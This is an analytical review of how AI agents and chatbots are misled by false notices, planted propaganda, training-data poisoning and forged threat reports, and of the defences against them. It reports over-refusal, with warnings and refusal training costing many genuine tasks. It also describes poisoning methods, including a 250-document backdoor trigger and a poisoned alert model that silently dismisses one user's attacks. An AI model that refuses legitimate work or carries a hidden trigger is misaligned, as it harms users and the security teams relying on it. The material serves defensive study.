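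Suppose an office receives 10,000 notices, of which 100 are false. Gemini would act on 29 of the false notices without the warning and 7 with it, so the warning prevents 22 harmful actions. It would handle 89% of the 9,900 genuine notices without the warning and 48% with it, so the warning leaves about 4,060 more genuine tasks undone, or about 185 for each harmful action prevented.

In general, if a share p of notices is false, the number of genuine tasks lost for each harmful action prevented is:

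(1 − p)/p × (fall in genuine completion ÷ fall in harmful actions)

For Gemini, the second part is 41 ÷ 22, or about 1.9. If half of all notices were false, as in the experiment, the warning would lose about two genuine tasks for each harmful action it prevented. If only 1 in 100 were false, the first part of the formula would be 99, so even a small loss of genuine work could mean many lost tasks for each harmful action prevented. The table applies the same calculation to all five models.

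| Model | Harmful actions, without and with warning | Genuine tasks, without and with warning | Genuine tasks lost per harmful action prevented, if 1 in 100 notices is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% → 53% | 96% → 78% | 81 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 83% → 79% | 99% → 97% | 50 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% → 97% | 100% → 100% | 0 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 72% → 52% | 99% → 92% | 35 |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 29% → 7% | 89% → 48% | 185 |

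The figures for Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B rest on differences of a few points and are very rough. When a model leaves a task undone, the user can usually see the refusal and do the job by hand. If that takes two minutes, 185 undone tasks add about six hours of work, which is less harmful than a large fraudulent payment but more harmful than a wrong calendar entry. Gemini refused every login and payment notice even without the warning, so the warning prevented harm only from false logistics notices, which are often less harmful.

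A warning need not disrupt legitimate work this much. Wu and colleagues added one sentence telling the model that it might meet scam sites and should check before paying or giving out information. In the three models they tested with it, the rate of completed frauds fell by 24 percentage points, and the rate of completed errands on legitimate sites fell by 3. If 1 errand in 100 involved a scam, about 12 legitimate errands would be lost for each fraud prevented. Without the warning, there were 132 failures in which a model named a risk but went ahead anyway. With it, 130 of these became refusals that alerted the user to the risk.

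The difference is probably due in part to what the models could check. The scam websites showed evidence of fraud on the page, so a model could find it by looking more carefully. The false notices often contained no sign that they were false, and none of the four tools could look anything up. A model that followed the advice to verify the claim first could therefore only decline, whether the notice was false or genuine. The website test was also easier because some fake seals and endorsements appeared only on the scam sites. Its estimate of the downside comes from just 53 legitimate sites.

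So a warning to verify is likely to work best when the model has a way to do so, such as a staff directory or a list of known suppliers. Access alone may not be enough. When Wu and colleagues gave two models permission to consult other websites, neither did so in 100 attempts.

### Training a model to decline

Kanaan and colleagues also fine-tuned two of the models, training them further on a small set of examples. The training set had 249 false notices, each followed by a refusal, and 249 genuine ones, each followed by the requested action. Because any practice with tools could change a model's behaviour, they trained control versions for the same length of time on genuine examples only. They then tested every version on the 204 real attacks and 203 genuine requests.

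| Model and test | Harmful actions: untrained | Control | Trained to decline | Genuine tasks: untrained | Control | Trained to decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, rating first | 78% | 97% | 27% | 98% | 100% | 97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no rating | 92% | 98% | 71% | 98% | 100% | 99% |
| Gemma-2-9B, rating first | 87% | 99% | 16% | 98% | 99% | 84% |
| Gemma-2-9B, no rating | 94% | 99% | 44% | 98% | 100% | 99% |

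The control versions became easier to mislead than the untrained ones. Examples in which the right answer is always to act seem to teach the model to act on everything, so an organisation that fine-tunes a model on its own routine work could make it easier to mislead.

Training on refusals had a much larger effect than any of the prompts. With the rating question, it cut harmful actions by 70 points in Llama and 83 in Gemma relative to the controls. If 1 notice in 100 were false, Llama would lose about 2 genuine tasks for each harmful action prevented, and Gemma about 19, compared with the untrained models. Adding a prebunk to the trained models reduced harm further but lowered the share of genuine tasks completed to 76% in Llama and 72% in Gemma, and the researchers advise against combining the two.

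Without the rating question, the protection was much weaker. In Llama, it also varied so much across the three training runs that the training may have had no benefit. Anyone who adopts this kind of training should keep the rating question and accept that models like Gemma will complete somewhat fewer genuine tasks.

It is unclear what the trained models learned to recognise. In the university example, the false notice sets a same-day deadline and threatens a loss, while the genuine notice paired with it is a mild announcement about a fair. A model could do well on such pairs by declining anything urgent, but real agencies also send urgent notices. The real attacks in the test came from other sources, which is reassuring, but the attackers could not adapt because the researchers fixed every message in advance and gave each model one chance to respond. An attacker who noticed the refusals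 could drop the deadline, or switch from asking for payments to sending false schedule changes. Training and testing also used the same four tools, so the protection may not carry over to others.

### The case for "immunising" models

Some researchers call this kind of protection immunisation, an idea borrowed from psychology. *Psychological inoculation can reduce susceptibility to misinformation in large rational agent networks* explains that, according to inoculation theory, people who meet a weakened form of a misleading argument, together with its refutation, become better at resisting the full version. Prebunking applies this theory. It has a good record with people, but the prebunks in *Beyond Belief* protected models no better than a plain warning did.

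In *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) propose protecting models by training them to reject false claims. They argue that filtering falsehoods out of the training data leaves a model with no practice in rejecting them, and that ordinary training on human preferences mixes truthfulness with many other goals. Their method adds a small number of false claims, each labelled as false and paired with a correction, to a larger set of truthful examples. They applied it to four open models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, using 1,611 claims that fact-checkers had debunked. Afterwards, the models rejected 76% of new false claims on average, up from 46%, and scored 12 points higher on a test of common misconceptions, with little loss of general knowledge.

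These gains are sizeable, but they were measured on 200 false claims, so they could reflect a general shift towards disbelief rather than a better ability to tell true from false. Raza and colleagues warn that a heavily immunised model might refuse legitimate questions that resemble misinformation. Gemma-2-9B showed the same kind of problem when it did worse on genuine tasks after Kanaan's training. Protection was also weaker on unfamiliar subjects. A model trained only on false health claims rejected 84% of new false health claims, but 69% of false claims about science and 62% about politics.

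A larger problem is that the experiment measured the model's answers, which are a poor guide to its actions. Kanaan's training succeeded with examples that showed the model what to do when a user asks it to act on a false notice. A model that has only learned to call a claim false might still carry out the request. False logistics notices also give a model little to learn from. Raza and colleagues want models to learn the typical language of misinformation, such as vague references to experts, invented citations and emotional appeals. A false notice that a hearing has moved to another room contains none of these, and no fact-checker will have published a correction.

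The psychologists Sander van der Linden and Yara Kyrychenko of the University of Cambridge recommend a different technique, also called "inoculation prompting", in a 2026 commentary in *The Lancet Digital Health*. According to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation*, developers would train a model on false health claims while a system prompt explicitly tells it to produce misinformation. Once they replace that prompt with one that asks for help, the model should be more likely to answer truthfully or challenge false claims.

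The evidence for inoculation prompting comes from a different problem, in which training data teaches a model something unwanted along with something useful. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and in capitals. When they added an instruction to always speak Spanish during training, the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English once the instruction was removed. Their explanation is that the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, so training changes the model's general habits less. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, used the same method to stop models from learning to write code that passes the supplied tests but fails on everything else.

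In both papers, the technique keeps a model from picking up a bad habit from flawed training data. Tan and colleagues compare their models with ones trained on the same data without the instruction, so a good result means the training did less damage. That could help a developer who has to use data containing false claims, but it gives little reason to expect a model to resist false messages from someone else better than it did before the training. Van der Linden and Kyrychenko's proposal remains a prediction until someone tests it on false inputs.

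### Checking each action separately

If models judge better than they act, another option is to add a separate judgement before each action. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this on older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Its 328 simulated cases covered dangerous actions in general, such as deleting files to free up space without checking whether anyone needs them.

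The models recognised more than 98% of the dangers when they read a short description of each case, and 60% to 88% when they read a full record of an agent's steps. When they worked as agents in the same situations, they acted safely no more than 26% of the time. This last figure is low partly because the researchers had selected cases in which an agent had already done something dangerous. The gap between recognising a danger and avoiding it was not clearly smaller for more capable models or for those that reason at length.

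Tang and colleagues then added a verifier, a second copy of the same model that reviews each proposed action and sends it back with criticism if it seems risky. Another step first turns the record into a short description, because models spot dangers best in that form. GPT-4o acted safely in 9% of cases on its own, 54% with safety guidelines in its prompt and 72% with the verifier. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 5%, 17% and 45%. Every case was dangerous, so these rates do not measure how many harmless actions the verifier would block. Each review also adds at least one more call to the model.

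A verifier can catch only what a model can notice. It should work well against a suspicious payment, which models readily identify when asked, and less well against a plausible change of schedule, because a second copy of the model knows no more about the schedule than the first. A policy gate that holds certain actions for human approval does not depend on the model noticing anything. For transactions, Wu and colleagues suggest that developers check the important terms just before the final step, when comparing them with the user's original request would reveal an unexpected fee or a private payee.

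## False claims planted on the web and in training data

A false claim on a public web page can reach a language model in two ways. A chatbot with web search may retrieve the page and repeat the claim the same day. Or a crawler, a program that copies web pages in bulk, may collect the page for a training set, and a model trained on it may repeat the claim a year later without naming a source. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), a study by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), points out that an operator can block a bad site from a chatbot's searches, but it describes full retraining, which is very expensive, as the only cure for a falsehood that a model has already learned.

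### Propaganda networks and data voids

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites, about 150 of them according to Sadeghi's *AI and Data Voids* (2025). According to DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026), the French agency VIGINUM exposed the network in 2024 and traced it to Tigerweb, an IT company in Crimea that the EU later sanctioned. The sites mostly copy material from Russian state outlets and Telegram channels, which lets sanctioned outlets keep reaching readers abroad. DFRLab and the Finnish company Check First have counted more than 3.7 million articles.

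Publishing many pages probably helps such a network because more pages will match more of the questions that people ask, and copies of one story can pass for separate reports. The models that Schuster and colleagues tested gave extra weight to a claim just because it appeared twice.

Volume matters most in a data void, a subject on which little reliable material exists. Sadeghi gives an example from January 2025, when Russian state media claimed that a Russian strike on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih had killed Jepp Hansen, a Danish pilot training Ukrainian forces. The Danish military denied the story. Previously the name had led only to an obscure 19th-century immigrant to the United States, so chatbots had almost nothing else to draw on, and several repeated the invented story. When Sadeghi's colleagues asked about the massacre in Bucha, which reporters from many countries had covered,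 every leading chatbot except DeepSeek correctly blamed Russia.

### Evidence of intent

Mass publication does not show that anyone is targeting language models, because the same pages are also a way to evade sanctions and attract human readers. Other evidence is needed to show intent. Sadeghi reports that in January 2025 the Kremlin propagandist John Mark Dougan told a meeting in Moscow that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

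Files leaked in 2026 provided stronger evidence. *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal ‘Cognitive Strikes’ on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026) describes several dozen files from the Social Design Agency, a Russian PR firm under US, British and EU sanctions. The investigation by Delfi Estonia and the journalists' network OCCRP found that officials of the Russian presidential administration oversaw the firm's work. One file lists eight projects for 2026, including an AI-driven "self-filling knowledge base" aimed at Germany, with more than 200,000 pages already in its database.

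An English translation of that file, *Projects 2026*, appeared on Kremlin opponent Mikhail Khodorkovsky's blog. It describes the knowledge bases as clones of Wikipedia and gives monthly targets for the German one: edit 100 articles, promote 200 in search engines, and run 500 rounds of "training" six AI platforms on the edited articles. A similar project for Armenia has the same targets.

The file is good evidence that a contractor working for the Kremlin planned to influence AI platforms as part of its work. It contains no explanation of what "training" a platform involves, and the agency wrote the figures itself for a client it wanted to impress. The agency is a different company from Tigerweb, so its plans are not direct evidence of the Pravda network's purpose.

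Israel, like Russia, has been linked to efforts to influence chatbots. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* (October 2026) recounts a *Guardian* report on a website that posed as an American think tank and published more than half a million words in nine days to prime chatbots with pro-Israel arguments. A Quincy Institute researcher found that an advertising firm had built the site and that the Israeli government had paid the firm nearly a million dollars through subcontracts.

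### What audits of chatbots have found

Auditors test chatbots by asking them about known false claims and counting the bad answers. Many audits come from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. It also sells AI developers a feed of debunked claims and the sites that spread them, so it has a commercial interest in finding failures. Its results are still useful, but readers need to check what each percentage measures.

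In July 2026, NewsGuard and the US broadcaster NPR audited chatbots and search engines for NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*. They wrote 30 questions about 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. Half the questions were neutral and half assumed the false story was true, for example by asking why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. NewsGuard put the questions to six chatbots with web access, and NPR collected results from four search engines, three of which also produced AI summaries.

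The chatbots debunked the narrative about three-quarters of the time. To compare them with ordinary search, NPR counted only complete failures. A chatbot failed if it did not challenge the narrative at all, and a page of search results failed only if every relevant link repeated the narrative uncritically. The chatbots failed less often than the search results, and the AI summaries failed more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the narratives, while Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of those it answered. Bing produced a summary for fewer than half of the questions, so its result rests on at most 14 answers.

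Google objected that such questions are rare in normal use, and that many of the "failed" responses included useful context. The second objection is partly right. Meta AI's response to a question about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France attributed the story to a French magazine that had never published it, but its sixth paragraph included a statement that no official confirmation could be found. NPR did not count this as debunking the story. An official who read only the first paragraph would believe it.

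Another NewsGuard audit, *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, August 2026), reports that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. Most of the gap comes from refusals, because the Chinese chatbots often decline to discuss subjects sensitive in Beijing, and NewsGuard counts a refusal as a failure to debunk. A refusal leaves the user uninformed but does not pass on the falsehood, so the comparison is weak evidence of which models are more easily misled.

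*Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), an audit from July 2026, counted how often 11 chatbots repeated 10 false pro-China claims. DeepSeek, the only Chinese chatbot tested, repeated them in 40% of its answers, compared with 38% each for France's Mistral and the American You.com. Across all 11, the rate was 24% in English and 33% in Mandarin. The chatbots repeated claims about Taiwan more often (35%) than claims about the West (20%), probably because few international outlets cover Taiwanese local news. The figures for individual chatbots are less reliable, because each gave only 20 answers per language. For example, the rate for Meta's chatbot rose from 10% in English to 25% in Mandarin, a difference of three answers.

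The wording of a question can matter more than its subject. Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan, in *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia*, a September 2026 study by the Armenian news outlet CivilNet, tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude on seven narratives from that year's election campaign. They asked each question twice in three languages, which gave 504 answers. The models produced propaganda in 7.2% of answers to neutral questions and 4.2% of answers to questions with a false premise. The rate rose to 53.3% when the prompt told the model to play a role, such as a pro-Russian analyst, and argue the case. That last figure reflects models complying with a request for propaganda more than being misled.

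Of the chatbots' 12 wrong answers to neutral questions, 11 confirmed the narrative that world-famous artists had criticised Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan. The chatbots gave 24 answers on that narrative, and made only one error in 144 answers on the other six. The story had spread through faked videos of two rock singers, but the answers that Hovhannisyan and colleagues quote name other artists, and CivilNet could find no such criticism from them. The chatbots may have absorbed the planted story or made up examples to suit a broad question, and the audit does not show which.

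### Grooming or data voids

"LLM grooming" means publishing falsehoods so that language models will pick them up. The term spread after a March 2025 NewsGuard audit. According to Sadeghi, the ten chatbots in the audit repeated claims from the Pravda network a third of the time. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues dispute that account in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025, *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*). They argue that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of questions, chose obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and did not separate answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation.

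In their own audit, Alyukov and colleagues put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, asking each question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers cited Pravda in support of a false claim. Almost all the Pravda citations were in answers to narrow questions about details that only Pravda sites had covered. NewsGuard's questions accounted for 14 of the citations and the researchers' own for 20. The researchers reason that if Russia had successfully groomed the models, Pravda citations should appear across all kinds of questions. They conclude that the chatbots cited these sites because they found no better sources.

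The evidence for a contrast between narrow and broad questions is limited, because only three of the 13 questions were broad, but a larger study supports it. For the Institute for Strategic Dialogue report *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) collected 300 answers to mostly broad questions about the war in Ukraine in five languages. About 18% of the answers cited sources attributed to the Russian state, such as RT, but only two links across all the answers led to the Pravda network.

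Grooming and data voids are compatible explanations. Grooming describes what the publishers intend, and data voids explain why their pages sometimes succeed. Riddle, an online journal on Russian affairs, also argues that the findings are compatible. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that Pravda is exploiting voids on purpose, since it translates everything its sources publish, whether or not Western media have covered the subject. But a network that copies everything will fill many voids unintentionally. The leaked files, which came to light after the study, strengthen the case that some operators intend to influence AI platforms, but they don't raise the measured success rate.

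None of these audits shows whether planted text has changed what models learn in training. The chatbots could search the web, so a bad answer might have come from a page they had just found. Maristany de las Casas says outsiders have too little access to data to judge whether grooming is happening on a large scale.

The dispute matters for choosing a safeguard, because blocking hostile sites would be enough only if a few of them were the main problem. Sadeghi reports that by May 2025 some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but repeated the same stories from other propaganda sites. The network also keeps adding domains. In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's study, ChatGPT cited an RT article reposted on a little-known Azerbaijani site, which a block on RT's own address would miss. Mistral told NewsGuard that its chatbot already blacklists untrustworthy sites, yet the chatbot was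 among the worst performers in NewsGuard's audit of English and Mandarin answers.

If the problem is missing information, the remedy is to supply it or to warn of the gap. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines warn the chatbot when a query hits a data void, and work with news organisations to publish reliable material in advance. Search engines already show such warnings to people, though inconsistently. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert whom NPR interviewed, has an easier method. He asks the chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again after its first answer, and says the second answer is usually better. None of these studies measured the effect of either remedy.

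### How planted text gets into training data

Training sets draw heavily on Common Crawl, a public archive that adds roughly two billion items a month. DFRLab searched it for known propaganda and found 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The Pravda site publishes a directory of its pages, which helps crawlers find them.

Archived text does not always reach a model. To test this, DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B, an older Meta model, the opening sentence of an article and checked whether it would complete the rest. The model reproduced almost word for word a 2023 RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times. It could not reproduce anything from Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, even though the archive held nearly 10,000 pages from one of its sites. Most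 pages from Glassbridge, a Chinese operation, never entered the archive in readable form because they load their text with a script that the crawler does not run.

DFRLab's test supports the claim that at least one model memorised at least one false article, which is narrower than DFRLab's conclusion that propaganda has already compromised training data. A model that can recite an article may still answer correctly when asked whether the laboratories existed, and DFRLab did not report testing that. It also could not test Pravda's articles, most of which appeared after the model's training data ended in December 2023.

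A state can also shape training data through its ordinary control of the press. Lin and Blachez cite a study, published in *Nature* in May 2026, of text about Chinese political leaders and institutions in a widely used open training set. Nearly a quarter of that text overlapped substantially with phrasing that the Chinese state had coordinated across its media.

An attacker without a website can post comments on other people's. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how many such comments would survive the journey into a training set. To avoid harming real sites, they inserted the comments into archived copies of web pages, then ran the pages through the published filters behind the Olmo 3 models. The chance for a randomly chosen page is a product of three shares:

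P(inclusion) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

That share is tiny, but it is about twice Wikipedia's share of documents in the same training set. The estimate may be too high, because some sites block automated comments in ways an archived page does not show. It also covers only one set of filters, and commercial developers may use stricter ones.

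### How few documents suffice

Developers once had reason to think that a few bad pages in the training data would have little effect among billions of good ones. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data, each containing a trigger phrase immediately followed by random gibberish.

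With 250 poisoned documents in their training data, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100. The largest model was just as vulnerable as the smallest, even though it was trained on over 20 times as much clean text and the poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of its training data. The success of this kind of attack depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data.

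Souly and colleagues used 250 documents to plant a trigger in a model, and did not test whether the same number could make a model repeat a false claim. People often apply the figure to propaganda anyway. DFRLab, for example, cites it as the number needed to compromise a model's answers. Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors (hidden responses to a trigger) with low-stakes effects. An artificial trigger phrase has almost no competing text in the training data, whereas a false claim about a well-known event has to compete with every accurate account of it. A claim in a data void would have less competition and might need fewer documents, but the study did not test that. It also did not test whether the trigger would survive the safety training that developers apply before release. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a different kind of trigger.

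Graf and colleagues combine the 250 poisoned documents with their own survival rate for planted comments, which implies that an attacker would have to try commenting on about 190,000 pages. The comparison is loose because the poisoned documents in the trigger experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, while the planted comments averaged 38 words on pages full of other text.

Their direct test of opinions is more relevant to propaganda. They trained small models on text containing a tiny proportion of comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, then measured how often each model preferred the favoured company. In the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, planted text making up 0.001% of the training data raised that preference from 52.5% to 63.7%. Raising the share to 0.1% increased the preference to 71.5%. Instruction tuning removed most of the effect, leaving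 a rise of 2 to 3 points at both levels, though smaller models kept more of it. Commercial models are far larger, so the trend is mildly reassuring, but instruction tuning may remove a preference between two companies more easily than a specific false fact.

### From false facts to later decisions

Answers to direct questions show only part of the harm. Alber and colleagues (2025), who reported in *Nature Medicine* that medical language models are vulnerable to poisoned training data, also had clinicians review passages the models wrote for harm, without knowing which model had written which passage. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, examined how false facts affect decisions that depend on them.

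Researchers gave eight models additional training that included 1,000 false statements about each of several countries, for example that Berlin is the capital of France. Control versions received the same training with the true capital in place of the false one. The models then answered questions in a guessing game, in which a player must pick a country's capital from eight city cards. The player uses only the model's answers to questions such as whether the capital of France is one of four listed cities. The player always follows the same rule, so any difference in its picks must come from differences in the models' answers.

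On direct questions, the poisoned models preferred the false capital 96% to 100% of the time. In the game, the player picked the false capital far less often than that, and only 2 to 14 percentage points more often than with the control versions. Overall accuracy fell by more than this increase. With Gemma-2-9B, picks of the false capital rose from 3% to 13%, but correct picks dropped from 88% to 62%, because the model's muddled answers often led the player to a third city. Direct questions can also miss damage. In some models trained on half as many false statements, a large share of the games that switched from the true capital to the false one involved facts that still passed the direct test.

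A second experiment used real misinformation. During Australia's bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had taken legal action against 183 people over various fire offences, but had charged only 24 over deliberately lit fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on 100 passages based on the posts and asked it for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. The claim about arson arrests appeared in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training and 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts. It appeared most often in the public briefings, in seven of nine. Only seven of the 15 false answers gave the number 183, so an auditor searching for that number would have missed the other eight.

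The passages made up almost 2% of the additional training text, a far larger share than an attacker could expect to achieve on the open web. The study therefore shows what happens once a model has learned a falsehood, but it does not show how likely a model is to learn one.

Training a model on correct facts may not fully undo the effects of false ones. After a model had learned false capitals in place of true ones, Tian and Rizoiu trained it on the true ones. It then preferred the right capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons, but a player using its answers picked correctly in only 11% of games, slightly worse than chance. With a clean model given the same correction, the player picked correctly in 88% of games. When the model had learned the false statements alongside true ones, as it would from the web, the player still picked correctly in 83% of games after correction. These results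 come from a single model and three training runs, but an agency that corrects a model should test it on the tasks it performs as well as on the corrected fact.

### A poisoned alert investigator

Security teams often have to worry about a smaller training set, the one used for fine-tuning. Many run open-weight models on their own computers to keep data in-house, and anyone can fine-tune such a model and share the result. In *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) imagine a critical-infrastructure security team replacing its alert-sorting model with a fine-tuned version that has a better benchmark score but that its maker has trained to ignore one user.

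They tested the idea by fine-tuning two models on 1,000 synthetic alerts, 850 benign and 150 malicious. For the poisoned versions, they added 100 malicious alerts from a user called Alice and labelled them all benign. The table shows each version's accuracy on ordinary alerts and the share of Alice's malicious alerts that it dismissed.

| Version | Llama-3.1-8B: accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B: Alice's alerts dismissed | Qwen3-4B: accuracy | Qwen3-4B: Alice's alerts dismissed |
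|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 18.0% | 0% | 17.3% | 0% |
| Clean fine-tuning | 96% | 20% | 86% | 71% |
| Poisoned fine-tuning | 82.7% | 100% | 82.7% | 100% |

A team that compared the poisoned model only with the original would see accuracy more than quadruple and might well install it. If it did, an intruder using Alice's account would never trigger an escalation.

The experiment makes the danger plausible, but it is unclear whether the poisoned models had a blind spot for Alice or had become too ready to dismiss alerts in general. Because 85% of the ordinary alerts were benign, a model that dismissed every alert would score about 85% on them, slightly more than the poisoned versions did, and the paper gives no separate figure for malicious alerts from other users. Either problem would be dangerous, but a general tendency to dismiss alerts would show up in any test that counted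 missed attacks. The clean Qwen model missed 71% of Alice's alerts without any poisoning, which suggests that such a general tendency is a real possibility. Karlsen and Eilertsen acknowledge that their alerts were much simpler than real ones.

They advise teams to weigh a model provider's reputation, to distrust benchmark scores for fine-tuned models, and to assess the risks before letting a model make automatic decisions. A team could also submit the same malicious alert under many different user names and see whether the verdict changes. This test takes little effort, but it finds the flaw only if the tester guesses which field matters, whereas a policy gate for high-risk alerts doesn't require that guess.

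### Data checks and their limits

Developers can check training data before a model learns from it. DFRLab recommends searching archives such as Common Crawl for known propaganda and removing it, which is practical for known sites. Smaller developers and makers of open-weight models would benefit most, since they rely more on public archives and tend to filter them less. Like blocking sites in web search, this filtering misses new domains and copies on unsuspected sites.

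Standard filters remove pages that are repetitive, badly written or in the wrong language, but they are not designed to detect false claims. They score whole pages, so a false comment under a good article shares the article's score. In Graf and colleagues' tests, 5.5% of pages with planted comments passed the filters, compared with 7.2% of the same kind of page with its original comments, a difference they do not consider significant. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. This rewriting removed strange material such as triggers and repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of the planted opinions remained because they read like ordinary prose.

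Graf and colleagues propose three checks on comments: stripping them out or filtering them separately, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing successive copies of a page to flag text that appeared between crawls. Each would discard or penalise honest contributions, such as a technician's comment that corrects an error in a manual. Website owners could help by requiring a login and limiting how fast one user can post. Graf and colleagues do not test how much poisoned text these measures would stop or how much useful text they would discard. None of them would stop an attacker who owns the site.

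Protection is likely to be weakest where reliable text is scarce. Graf and colleagues warn that an attacker can more easily saturate a language with false claims if it has little online text. They also warn that developers who publish their data sources and filters, as open research projects do, show attackers which defenses they need to get past.

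## Forged threat reports and the screening of sources

Intruders often use the same methods on many victims, but each victim sees only its own case. Organisations share threat intelligence to pool what they have seen. *A SoK for SoCs* (Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical report as containing an account of the attacker's methods and indicators of compromise, which are traces such as the addresses of the attacker's servers. Other organisations can then block those addresses and search their own computers for the same traces.

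*CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes how analysts at Microsoft produce threat reports. A crawler collects articles from the open web, and analysts reject the irrelevant ones and rank the rest. For each incident, they look for more material, partly by following links in the first article, and write a report with indicators, methods and countermeasures. One incident usually takes several hours. A language model can do some of the work at every step, and software can load the indicators the model extracts into a blocklist, a list of addresses that a firewall blocks.

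A forged report can put legitimate servers on a blocklist or keep hostile ones off it. If it lists a legitimate update server as hostile, every organisation that trusts the report may stop receiving updates. If it declares an attacker's server harmless, analysts may ignore alerts about it.

Open sources are easy to contaminate because anyone can post to them and attackers can copy the style of existing material. In one case, someone uploaded altered versions of a piece of ransomware to VirusTotal, a site for sharing suspicious files. Detection systems that relied on the site's data then classified the altered files as that ransomware.

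### Fake reports that fooled experts

Researchers showed that a language model could forge threat intelligence well before chatbots were common. In 2021, Ranade, Piplai and colleagues, based mainly at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on 1,000 security news articles, 16,000 records of software flaws and 500 technical reports on hacking groups. In *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models*, they describe giving the model the first sentence of a genuine text and having it write the rest. The results mixed fact and error, and one described the Chinese group APT41 as Russian.

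Ten security professionals with an average of 15 years' experience each judged 28 genuine and 28 generated texts. They accepted 206 of 280 genuine texts (74%) and 220 of 280 fakes (79%), so they were right 47.5% of the time, slightly worse than chance. (The paper also gives an accuracy of 36.8%, which does not match its counts.) They did not distinguish the fakes from the genuine texts and were strongly biased towards believing both, with a signal-detection criterion c of about −0.71.

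The experts could not use a search engine, which made the task harder than their normal work. But *AuthRank*, a later study by Jia, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), cites research by Huang and colleagues that also found people could not pick out generated threat intelligence, whatever their background.

Ranade and colleagues also gave a fake text about the SolarWinds hack, a major breach discovered in 2020, to software that extracts facts from text and stores them in a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts). A query for the methods used in the hack then returned two real and two invented ones, with nothing to tell them apart. In an article for The Conversation, the researchers warned that a fake report could distract analysts from real flaws, and suggested that systems check each claim against other sources, as most of the screening methods below do in some form.

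### Errors without an attacker

Models make many mistakes with threat reports even when every report is genuine. Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, gave GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 350 real reports averaging 3,009 words. Earlier studies with better results had mostly used single sentences or paragraphs. The table shows the range of results across the three models.

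| Item | Extracted items that were correct (precision) | Correct items that the model found (recall) |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking group | 87–89% | 87–89% |
| Campaign (group and start date) | 72–77% | 72–77% |
| Software flaws exploited | 67–72% | 87–90% |
| Method of entry | 53–68% | 74–83% |

When the models listed the software flaws that attackers had used in a campaign, about three in ten were wrong. Mezzi and colleagues blame the reports' length and background detail, since a report on one campaign often mentions other groups and attacks. Discarding low-confidence answers would not reliably remove the errors, because GPT-4o's confidence about software flaws differed from its accuracy by an average of 28 percentage points.

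These models date from 2024, but the problem persists in newer ones. Vasan and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.2 on the harder task of writing threat intelligence from raw evidence. The models separated malicious traces from harmless ones better than fixed rules did, but they found only a fraction of the indicators and made some claims the evidence did not support.

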